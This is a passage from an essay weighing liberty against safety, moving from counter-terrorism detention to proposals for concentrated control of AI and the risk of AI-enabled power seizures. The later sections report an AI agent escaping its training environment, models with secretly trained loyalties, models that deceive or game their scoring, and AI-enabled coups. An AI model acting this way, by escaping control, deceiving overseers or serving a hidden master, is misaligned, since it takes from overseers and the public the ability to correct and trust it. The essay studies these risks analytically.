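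*The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), an essay critical of the idea, describes a stricter version proposed by Bruce Ackerman, in which Congress could extend emergency powers only by larger and larger majorities. A small minority of legislators could eventually end the powers. This protects people whom the majority has forgotten, but the minority could also end the powers while the danger was still serious.

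With TPIMs, Parliament let the law last five years instead of one but limited an order against a particular person to two years, unless there was evidence of new terrorist activity. For the person under restriction, that limit matters more than a yearly debate in Parliament on renewing the law. It may also reduce security somewhat. Anderson warned in BBC News' *New terror laws could be less effective, warns watchdog* that hardened suspects might try to wait out the two years. Parliament raised the limit to five years in 2021.

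Independent review seems to have worked better than the yearly votes. In 2008 Carlile recommended a two-year limit, with exceptions, and Parliament adopted a stricter limit in 2011. But a reviewer cannot release anybody. Anderson read individual suspects' files to look for faults in the system, and declined to say whether he would have made the same decisions.

### Compensation

Compensation addresses the complaint that people who lose liberty get nothing in return. If everyone who gains safety pays them, they share in the gain, and the trade-off between people becomes a little more like one that a single person makes between their own liberty and safety.

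Compensating innocent detainees also shows residents what detention costs. In the invented city of a million people, detaining 1,000 people for a year prevented five expected deaths. If the city paid each innocent detainee £50,000, it would spend about £50 million, or £50 per resident and £10 million per life saved. Residents who would refuse to pay that much had found the measure acceptable only because other people bore the burden.

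Actual compensation has usually been late or small. In 1988, more than forty years after the camps closed, Congress apologized for the wartime internment and granted $20,000 each, but only to internees who were still alive. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights awarded several of the Belmarsh detainees less than 4,000 euros each, partly because Britain had devised the detention scheme in an emergency.

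Control orders raise another problem, because no court decided which of the 52 men were terrorists. Paying all of them might reward some dangerous people, while paying only those who could prove their innocence would exclude men who had never seen the evidence against them. A government could pay everyone it restricts for longer than a set period without a conviction, and accept that some of the money will go to the guilty. Even then, compensation works better as redress than as permission to detain, because someone who would never have sold a year of their life has still lost it.

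### Whether proportionality is balancing by another name

Courts in many countries combine several of these ideas in a test of proportionality. They ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim and whether a milder measure would be enough. Then they ask whether the benefit justifies the harm to the person's rights. This last step is balancing, and judges often call it that. Ignatieff, whose tests include human dignity, effectiveness and open review, also calls his approach "an ethics of balance".

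But many measures should fail before a court reaches the last step. Detention in the invented city fails because searches would prevent the same five deaths without locking anyone up. A court can see this without a common measure of liberty and safety. If searches were impossible, the court would have to weigh the two. It would still start from the harm to each detainee and make the government justify it, whereas Posner and Vermeule start by totaling the effects on society as a whole.

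Writing the rules also requires weighing, because whoever sets the standard of proof has to decide how many wrongful restrictions to accept to avoid missing one terrorist. A control order required reasonable suspicion, meaning that a minister thought a man might be involved in terrorism. TPIMs at first required reasonable belief, meaning that the minister thought he was. Anderson considered it reasonable to require proof that involvement was more likely than not, but expected this to leave some dangerous men free.

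Sunstein accepts this and still prefers rules. In a passage from *Laws of Fear*, quoted in *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2020), he argues that sensible governments "overprotect" liberties compared with ideal case-by-case balancing, because real governments are unlikely to balance ideally. A rule written in calm conditions will sometimes forbid a worthwhile measure, and the case for it depends on frightened officials making worse mistakes without it. After the internment and the detentions of 2001, that seems a reasonable assumption for measures that burden a small group. It is less obviously right for burdens that everyone shares, because voters can judge those for themselves.

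### Questions to ask about a proposed sacrifice of liberty

1. Who would lose liberty, and who would become safer?
2. Would officials still propose the measure if it fell on them and on most voters?
3. What evidence is there that it would make people safer, once we include the danger from the state?
4. Could a milder measure do the same work, even if it cost more money?
5. Would it take away something that no emergency can justify taking?
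6. Has the legislature clearly approved it, and can each person affected answer the evidence before an independent judge?
7. When does it end, both as a law and for each person under it, and who outside the government can check the secret evidence?
8. What will the government do for the people whom it restricts by mistake?

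## Proposals to concentrate control of AI, and who would give up what

Under concentrated control of AI, one or a few governments or companies decide who may build, study or use the most capable systems. Supporters think these systems are, or soon will be, too dangerous to leave to everybody. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes several ways they could cause a disaster. People could use them to develop new biological weapons, developers could lose control of a system that pursues its own goals, or a shift in the balance of power could lead to war. Like detention and surveillance after 2001, restrictions on AI would reduce some people's freedom to make people safer, so we can again ask who would lose freedom and who would become safer.

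Waldron and Cole asked who gives up liberty and who gains safety in the response to terrorism, but few writers seem to have asked this about AI. Scott's (2026) *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* comes closest. Scott compares two open letters from July 2026. In one, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other organizations called for wider use of AI models that institutions can download and modify. In the other, organized by employees of leading AI companies, more than 1,300 people asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced AI work. Scott thinks the letters point to a "two-tier arrangement" in which AI would spread through society while the few companies that build the best systems helped define the dangers and write the rules.

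Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, makes a related complaint about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wishes people could vote on whether companies may build unsafe superintelligence, since the companies are risking everyone's lives. Scott focuses mainly on corporate power and Dickens on the risks of superintelligence, so neither works out who would lose and who would gain under particular proposals. The account below does so by applying Waldron's question to cases Waldron didn't discuss.

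### One project run by the US government

The most centralized proposal would put the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project under the US government. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a race for AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but asks how to make it less dangerous if it happens.

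In her design, executive branch officials and a board of technical experts would lead the project. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or refuse important decisions, such as training a new model or giving AI systems wider permissions. Work would have to stop when a model crossed a preset danger threshold, and both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause. Workers who thought the project unsafe could object anonymously through a representative.

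The government might be able to stop anyone else from building AGI without banning it. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept contracts for national defence and can control the distribution of the materials and services they need. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, so if the project took most of the suitable computers, nobody else could train a comparable model. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a possible "de-facto ban", but adds that it may not be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

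These safeguards are mostly meant to stop the project from building something it cannot control. They would do less for a company that had lost its computers, because the board's members would be chosen for their knowledge of AI risk, not to represent outsiders. Hastings-Woodhouse does consider people in other countries. She wants the project to plan how to use a decisive lead without violence and without taking away its adversaries' sovereignty, but she admits that this may be impossible.

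### Dangerous abilities for approved users

A milder proposal leaves companies free to build powerful models but lets only approved customers use the most dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected companies and organizations that maintain important software, but did not release it to the public. Such a model is as useful to criminals who want to exploit a flaw as to engineers who want to repair it, so early access gives the engineers a head start.

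Here the company decides who counts as a defender, but governments may want to take over part of that decision. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report of 7 December 2026, describes rules under consideration at the NSA, which once collected Americans' phone records in bulk. One rule would limit commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had already said they were restricting their customers in this way.

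Selective access can protect people who never get access themselves. When approved engineers use the model to repair a popular browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. But the benefit depends on which software the approved users maintain. A small hospital that runs an old program written by a local firm gains nothing unless that firm also gets early access. Once criminals have a model with similar abilities, the hospital will face the same danger as everyone else, without having had that help.

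### Limits that companies agree on

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, presents the limits as a way to keep humanity in control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before exceeding each limit.

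OpenAI argues that companies must follow the same rules so that careful ones do not fall behind. It said that an AI agent had escaped its closed training environment in September, and that the company had then paused work on its strongest models, although this helped its competitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's essay doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not. OpenAI says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

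OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Under this proposal, companies would promise not to push perplexity below an agreed value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. To calculate perplexity, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word in a passage. If the correct pieces received probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the model's loss is *L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. For example, a model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4.

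Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build better successors that nobody supervises. But he thought loss was a seriously flawed basis for a limit, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. He also thought that companies could easily game such a limit and that it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

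This technical problem also affects who bears the burden. If two companies both stop at a perplexity of 4, but one can afford ten times as much reinforcement learning, the richer one can keep improving its models for much longer while still obeying the limit. A limit based on a test of what finished models can do would treat the two more equally, though someone would have to design a test that companies couldn't cheat.

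### Restraint on cryptography research

Official restraint on research went furthest in cryptography, in late 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked the companies to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

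The New York Times reported the request on 3 December. According to Faisal's summary (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They announced restrictions on customers but no pause in research. Reuters, however, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused. Its sources said that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google had nearly stopped the work in November.

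The NSA was also considering more lasting rules. AI researchers might need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography, and the agency might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Altman supported the government's role, saying questions such as "who sees what when" were for the government to decide.

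Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who co-founded a company in the field, disagreed with slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for disclosing weaknesses carefully, but says that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In her view, attacking encryption also strengthens it, since people trust an encryption method largely because many skilled people have tried to break it and failed. If American companies stop trying, any weakness remains for someone else to find.

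### Who would lose and who would be safer

| Proposal | Who loses freedom | Who becomes safer if it works | Who has no vote on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US government project | Companies and researchers outside the project | Everyone if it prevents a global disaster, mainly Americans if it preserves a military lead | Nearly everyone outside the United States |
| Approved users only | Customers and independent researchers without approval | People who use software that approved users repair | The public, while the company sets the terms |
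| Agreed limits on capability | Companies that reach the limit, and people who would have used stronger models | Everyone, if all developers comply | The public, unless a legislature adopts the limits |
| Restraint on cryptography | Researchers without clearance, and customers whose models refuse to help | People whose messages and money depend on weak encryption | Foreigners, and Americans who do not know the terms |

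None of these proposals imprisons anyone, so the losses they impose are very different from those at Belmarsh. A company forbidden to train a larger model loses a commercial freedom. Rawls's rule that liberty may be restricted only for the sake of liberty covers a short list of basic liberties, which includes freedom of speech and conscience but not freedom of contract or ownership of the means of production. The company is more like the restaurant owner on the old road in Waldron's example, who never had a right to passing trade. A government could compensate the company's shareholders if fairness required it.

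A mathematician barred from publishing a proof has a stronger complaint, because publishing is speech. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon that needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued because he could not freely publish an encryption program he had written. In 1996, a federal judge ruled that computer code was speech protected by the Constitution. The government eventually gave up most of its controls. Reuters described mandatory clearances for AI-backed code-breaking as potentially the strictest American restriction on cryptography since then.

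Clearances would also divide researchers by nationality. The US government normally grants them only to American citizens, so an Indian or Canadian cryptographer at an American company might have to leave a research team regardless of her record. Officials have reason to worry about foreign spies. Governments often require clearances for secret government work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. If the rules also applied outside the companies, they could bar a foreign professor in the United States from studying a problem that her American colleague could study freely. This would be a much smaller injustice than the detention of foreigners that Cole criticized, but it would rest on a similar presumption about citizens and foreigners.

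It is less clear how much liberty ordinary users of AI would give up. A customer whose model refuses to attack a widely used encryption method can still read, write and speak freely, so the loss is small for most people. It is larger for a journalist who wants to check whether a messaging application is safe for her sources. If people came to depend on AI to understand the law or check what their government tells them, excluding them from the best models would begin to affect their political liberties. The scope of a restriction therefore matters at least as much as whether it applies to a commercial product.

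Enforcement could turn a commercial restriction into a loss of civil liberties. At present, inspectors could look for forbidden training runs mainly in large data centres. If somebody learned to train an equally dangerous model on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch many homes and offices. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that if a technology ever let small groups destroy civilization, preventing that destruction might require surveillance of nearly everyone. The people watched would lose their privacy, though hardly any of them had ever wanted to train a model.

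The gains in safety are uneven too, especially in cryptography. The NSA has to protect American communications, but it also breaks codes. An agency that learns of a weakness first can warn the public, or keep the weakness secret and use it to read other people's messages. Secrecy may give Americans intelligence about their enemies, but it leaves everyone who uses the weak encryption exposed, including Americans. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked computers in British hospitals, and Microsoft said the program used methods stolen from the NSA. In December 2026, by contrast, the NSA issued a public warning sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei.

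### People without a vote

About 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States. They could not vote for the president who ran an American AGI project or the Congress that gave its board authority. A supporter could reply that a country may decide what happens in its own data centres, and that foreigners have no right to American technology. That reply addresses the complaint of a foreign customer who wants a better model, but not the concern of someone who fears that the project will fail. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, an uncontrolled AI could endanger humanity wherever it was built. People in Brazil or Nigeria would face that risk with no way to remove the officials who took it.

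Americans may not have much say either. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", although he calls the government's approach smart. The NSA has the expertise to test such models and may well have made good decisions, but voters cannot judge restrictions they haven't heard of. A researcher whose project is stopped for a secret reason also cannot easily show that the reason is wrong.

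Leaving companies alone would not give people a vote either. If a company's next model might escape control, the company is risking other people's lives to pursue its own goals, and most of those people have never been asked. Waldron's 2003 definition applies here in reverse, because giving a developer more freedom to train increases the risk to everyone else. Failing to restrict the developer is therefore also a choice about who bears a burden. Dickens extends the worry to beings that could never vote, such as farm animals and possible digital minds, which a system of liberties for humans may do little to protect.

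### If uncontrolled AI could kill everyone

The possibility of human extinction gives supporters of concentrated control a much better argument than most governments had after 2001. If uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, preventing that makes everyone safer, including the researchers and companies that lose some freedom, so the trade-off looks intra-personal.

Suppose that unrestricted development has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within the next few years, and that a single government project would reduce this to 5 per cent. A person with forty years left to live would gain two years of expected life. In the invented city, each detainee lost a year to detention and gained at most 1.75 hours of expected life. An AI researcher who had to change careers would give up far less than a detainee and gain thousands of times as much safety, so she might well accept the restriction for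 her own sake.

Stopping a company from training a dangerous model also differs from detaining people by mistake, because the company is endangering others and the detainees were not. Like a drunk driver stopped by the police, the company cannot fairly complain that it is being sacrificed for other people's safety. This comparison works well for a company about to build a system it can't control, but less well for a university laboratory that merely needs the same kind of computers, or for a customer with a harmless question about encryption.

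Even if everyone gains, the burdens can be unfair. A government that bars others from building AGI while building it itself gives up little and may gain a great deal of power. In the village threatened by bandits, every farmer is safer when someone stands guard, but the farmers would still have reason to complain if one family kept all the weapons and never took a turn on guard. Cullity's condition that a cooperative scheme must distribute its burdens fairly also applies to an AGI project like this. An outsider could reasonably accept the project as better than nothing and still demand a share in its decisions.

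The size of the danger is also in dispute, and the argument depends heavily on it.

| Fall in each person's risk of death | Expected life gained by someone with forty years left |
|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 2 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 15 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 3.5 hours |

If a mathematician considers leaving her field as bad as losing a year of life, she should accept the loss for her own sake only if it lowers her risk by more than 2.5 in 100. If the actual reduction is 1 in 1,000, she loses much more than she gains, and supporters would have to justify her loss by the benefit to other people. The trade-off therefore becomes more inter-personal as the danger shrinks. Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that there is little scientific consensus on how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, and quotes Anthropic's view that it could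 be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

With most emergency measures, a government can act on a guess and produce evidence soon afterwards. Extinction leaves no chance to correct a mistake, so a supporter of AI restrictions can fairly say that waiting for proof might be fatal. Still, some evidence should appear before the danger does. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests watching whether models deceive people, exploit flaws in how developers score them, or let users talk them out of their safety rules. If methods for preventing such behaviour keep working as models grow, the problem is probably easier than feared. She also wants one team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage and a separate team to manage the risk. This would make the estimates more trustworthy, though both teams would still belong to the project whose power depends on those estimates.

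Many of the harms that these proposals address would not affect everyone. Broken encryption could empty bank accounts and expose dissidents but would not wipe out humanity, and people who had already switched to newer encryption would suffer much less. A race for AGI might protect Americans from a hostile government that would otherwise build it first. It could also make people living under that government less safe, and if haste led American engineers to skip tests, it would increase the danger for everyone. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a government project to aim at beating its adversaries, but thinks its leaders should remain willing to give up the race. An official who cites extinction to defend a measure that mainly preserves a national lead is claiming a benefit for everyone that most people would not receive.

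Supporters also need to compare concentrated control with the best alternative, not only with unrestricted development. If an international treaty to stop building the most dangerous systems would reduce the chance of extinction from 10 to 6 per cent, and the government project would reduce it to 5, most of the two-year gain would be available without the project. The project would lower the risk by only one more percentage point, which is about five months of expected life for someone with forty years left. If a rival country felt threatened and the project gave that country's citizens an extra 2 per cent chance of dying in a war, their total risk would be about 7 per cent, so they would be better off with the treaty.

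These numbers could easily be the other way round. A supporter of the project might say that some government would secretly break any treaty, leaving the chance of extinction at 9 per cent, and that only a well-guarded project could do better. This is a serious objection, because computer programs are easier to hide than missiles. But it is a claim about which measure would work, and the fact that extinction would be terrible for everybody does not support it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project itself develop ways to verify a treaty, possibly including controls built into AI chips. If these worked, they would weaken the case for keeping the project under one country's control.

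### A halt for everyone and control that exempts the controllers

Dickens wants the major countries to sign a treaty against building dangerous AI, and prefers this both to control by a few and to spreading powerful AI widely. The treaty would bind the American government and the leading companies along with everyone else, whereas a single project would in practice forbid others to do what it was doing itself. Both restrict freedom to prevent a disaster, but supporters of a treaty need to show only that nobody can yet build such systems safely. Supporters of a single project must also show that the people controlling it would be safer than anyone else.

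A halt passes Justice Jackson's equal-burden test much more easily, since officials would impose on others only what they accepted for themselves. It could still leave some people worse off. Suppose a patient has five years to live, and stronger AI would give her a one in five chance of a treatment worth another twenty years. A halt would take away that chance, and with it about four years of expected life. If the halt lowered the risk of extinction by four percentage points, she would gain only about two and a half months in return. A healthy person of twenty would be subject to the same rule, but the patient would sacrifice much more, mostly for other people's benefit. A fair treaty might therefore allow narrower medical AI systems that posed little danger.

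A halt can also preserve existing inequalities. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and barred the other members from acquiring any. The five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons. If governments stopped all training of advanced AI tomorrow, the companies and countries with the best models would keep their lead. A ceiling on capability, by contrast, restricts the leaders first and lets others catch up. The limits OpenAI proposed are ceilings, which is a point in their favour, since OpenAI would be among the first to give something up. Scott's worry still applies, because the same companies would have great influence over how high the ceiling was and how to measure it.

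Any halt needs someone to enforce it. Dickens expects a treaty to require monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down data centres remotely if one party breaks the agreement. He adds that a plan to give everyone equally capable AI would need much the same controls, since someone would have to stop any developer from getting far ahead. Enforcers would have considerable power under either plan, but they would not need to have the forbidden AI, just as international inspectors check nuclear reactors without having nuclear weapons.

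The NSA's reported plans for cryptography do exempt the NSA itself. The companies would pause work or continue under supervision, while the agency, which made the request, could keep looking for weaknesses and would receive any the companies found. A general halt is hardly possible, because nobody can verify that mathematicians in every country's intelligence service have stopped thinking about codes. But replacing the weak encryption is possible, and would concentrate less control. After the December warning, Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their move to stronger methods. These protect users of any nationality, and adopting them doesn't require any researcher to stop work.

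Replacing encryption takes time, and publishing a weakness too early would hurt people who rely on systems that are slow to be updated, such as patients of hospitals with old computers. That is a good reason to delay publication while engineers repair the most important systems. This risk would justify a permanent clearance system only if officials could show that careful disclosure, with a deadline for each finding, would leave people in much greater danger than a clearance system would.

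## Whether those who control AI for safety could abuse it

A government or company that keeps dangerous AI away from everyone else still has it. Waldron's warning that a state may turn its emergency powers on its own people therefore also applies to concentrated control of AI. It may apply more strongly, because every ruler so far has needed many people to carry out orders, and advanced AI could do much of their work.

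### People who can refuse an order

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag out the lawmakers. The commander didn't do it, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

Rulers are weaker when they can't be sure which generals will obey, though a general's refusal doesn't always save anyone. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other officers led the soldiers who killed at least hundreds of people.

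Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, who all have some power to refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this constraint. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a leader would need the consent of far fewer people.

Suppose a ruler's plot needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 64 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal can lead to many, but replacing them with such systems still improves the ruler's odds.

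Replacing people with machines would matter less if the machines also refused unlawful orders. An AI system could in principle be harder to intimidate than an officer whose family can be threatened. Much therefore depends on whom the AI obeys, and Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could go wrong. The head of a government or company could openly make an AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly train such a loyalty into a system that seems neutral, and later tests might miss it. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that would help them seize power, for example by designing weapons or breaking into computers. Some proposals for concentrated control would deliberately create such exclusive access to keep the same abilities from criminals.

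Fewer employees also means fewer people who can warn the public. Americans learned about the bulk collection of their phone records from a contractor's leak. An agency whose analysts were all AI systems would face little risk of a person leaking its secrets this way.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that doesn't require a plot. It argues that states have served their citizens reasonably well because they needed people's work and participation. A state that got most of its money by taxing AI profits would need its citizens much less, and could gradually come to ignore them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* similarly predicts that if AI systems displaced human workers, most people would have much less political power.

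Oil revenue is a rough comparison. Some governments that live on it care little what their citizens think, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Other things besides dependence on taxpayers can restrain a government, but they might be hard to build once that dependence has gone.

### A lead of a few months

A company could gain this kind of power too. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the observation that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software engineers already use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them. Auditors, police forces and armies may eventually depend on AI in the same way.

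Those who control AI for safety are less able to abuse it while several companies have equally good systems. In June 2026, Cotra judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. But if AI takes over most AI research and speeds it up enormously, a lead of a few months could mean a very large gap in capability. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its rival. If a measure of capability doubles once a year, the leader's models score about 19 per cent higher than the rival's. If it doubles every month, they score eight times as high.

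The leader's AI might then be too advanced for anyone else's AI to check. Cotra imagines people having to rely on Claude, Anthropic's model, to protect them from Claude itself. If the army and the police used an AI that secretly obeyed the company's chief executive, it would be as though "foreign double agents" ran the government. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons.

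As Cotra says, the argument depends on very fast progress. If the leader's advantage grew over years, governments and competitors would have time to respond. Even a company with brilliant AI needs electricity, factories and offices, and a government can send the police to all of them. One of Cotra's readers, Linch, thought governments were much more likely to partly or fully nationalize the companies, which would give the executive branch great control over what the AI was trained to do.

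Cotra thinks it would be difficult to keep several companies level, and that a closer race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in legally requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Companies would also need internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. A third party would check that they complied.

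The duty to sell conflicts with the reason for restricting dangerous models. If anyone can buy a model that is very good at attacking software, criminals can too. A narrower duty could require companies to give their best internal models only to courts, legislatures and independent testers. That would preserve some of the check on companies without giving the public dangerous models, but it would also give more officials access to them.

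### A 23 per cent chance

In November 2026, Forethought published an estimate of how likely such a seizure of power is. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The pseudonymous writer combined personal judgement with a simple model whose inputs are the writer's own, more detailed guesses. The ranges around the result are wide.

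More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest shares come from an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and from an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders account for about 8 per cent of the risk. The writer considers them less dangerous mainly because their own governments could notice the threat and stop them.

The 23 per cent figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. Someone who doubts either assumption would get a lower figure. If the chance of superintelligence this century is 80 per cent, and the chance that developers then solve alignment is 60 per cent, the chance that both happen and a tiny group takes control is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 11 per cent. If developers fail to solve alignment, people face the loss of control that supporters of a single project want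 to prevent.

The estimate also combines every route, so it can't show how much risk a particular proposal would add. A single American project, for example, might make it less likely that an autocracy gets ahead but more likely that an American president and the people running the project take power together. These are the two largest routes, so supporters of the project can cite the first and critics the second.

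### Less extinction, more tyranny

Suppose that without concentrated control, everybody has a 10 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe and a 2 per cent chance of living under permanent rule by a few. Suppose also that concentrated control reduces the chance of extinction to 6 per cent but raises the chance of permanent rule to 8 per cent, because it creates a small group with the means to take over.

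Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 and permanent rule as a loss of *b*. An outsider's expected loss is 10 + 0.02*b* without concentrated control and 6 + 0.08*b* with it. Outsiders therefore gain from concentrated control only if *b* is below 66.7, which means permanent rule would have to be less than two-thirds as bad as extinction.

| How bad permanent rule is for an outsider, if extinction is 100 | Expected loss without concentrated control | Expected loss with concentrated control |
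|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 66.7 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 80 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

The people who would become the rulers lose at most 6 under concentrated control, since ruling does them no harm. Without it they lose at least 10, so they gain at least 4 from it, however terrible their rule would be for everyone else. They may be sincere about the danger of extinction, but they would have reason to support the plan even if it made everyone else worse off. Similarly, Dragu's security agency preferred less privacy whether or not the public became safer.

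It is hard to say how bad permanent rule would be. For someone with forty years left to live, it would be two-thirds as bad as extinction if those years were worth only as much as about thirteen years of ordinary life. 80,000 Hours notes that almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, and most of them presumably value their lives more than that. But they can hope that the regime will fall, or that their children will live somewhere better. A permanent regime with AI police would take away those hopes, and a cruel one could be worse than extinction.

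The regime might also treat outsiders unequally. Suppose *b* is 30 for nine people out of ten, who live fairly comfortably, and 90 for the tenth, who belongs to a persecuted minority. Concentrated control reduces the expected loss of each of the first nine by 2.2 and increases that of the tenth by 1.4. Total expected loss falls, so a government that looked only at the total would approve, even though the minority would face a worse future for the sake of everyone else's safety.

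Whether outsiders gain depends heavily on the chance of abuse. They gain if *b*, the loss from permanent rule, as a share of the loss from extinction, is less than the fall in the risk of extinction divided by the rise in the risk of permanent rule. If safeguards kept the risk of permanent rule down to 4 per cent, outsiders would gain unless such rule were more than twice as bad as extinction. If concentrated control reduced the risk of extinction only from 10 to 9 per cent, and the other numbers were as first assumed, they would gain only if permanent rule were less than one-sixth as bad as extinction. Someone who wants concentrated control for the sake of safety therefore has a strong reason to want safeguards against the people in charge.

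### Trusting the right people

Some supporters answer that the right people should be in charge. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticizes this answer in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He is replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who wants to keep open the option of having the AI companies that care most about safety race ahead of the others. These companies would build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful competitors caught up.

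Buterin believes that Alexander means well, but judges the plan by a test from Alexander's own earlier writing. Alexander had praised methods, such as honest debate, that work better for people who are right. He argued that violence and propaganda work equally well for everyone, so people who rely on them can win only by luck. Buterin thinks that racing to build the strongest AI fails this test, because a nationalist who wants his country to dominate the world would follow the same plan and give the same reason, that he is one of the good guys.

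Alexander's supporters could answer that less careful companies will race anyway. If so, a careful company that stops gives up its lead and makes nobody safer. That may be true, but every competitor can say the same about the others, and outsiders have no good way to tell which to believe. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his view.

### Whether many AIs would be safer than one

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, regards concentration of power as the greatest risk from AI in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He thinks the restrictions proposed to prevent misuse could themselves lead to totalitarianism, and he wants as many people as possible to have capable systems. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up with family stories about how the government lied to its citizens.

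He argues for wide access because it helps people defend themselves. The owner of a website can use AI to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. AIs controlled by different people can also check one another. He thinks several competing companies with closed models would be much less risky than one laboratory, and that open models would reduce the risk further, but he doesn't insist that every model be free to download.

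The argument works best for software, because one engineer's fix can protect millions of users within days. It works less well for biological weapons. If AI helped one person make a new virus, a million other people with equally good AI would still have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. In *two ai futures to choose from* (July 2026), Naam accepts that accidents and malicious uses would happen in a world with many AIs, but he expects such a world to be resilient enough to survive them.

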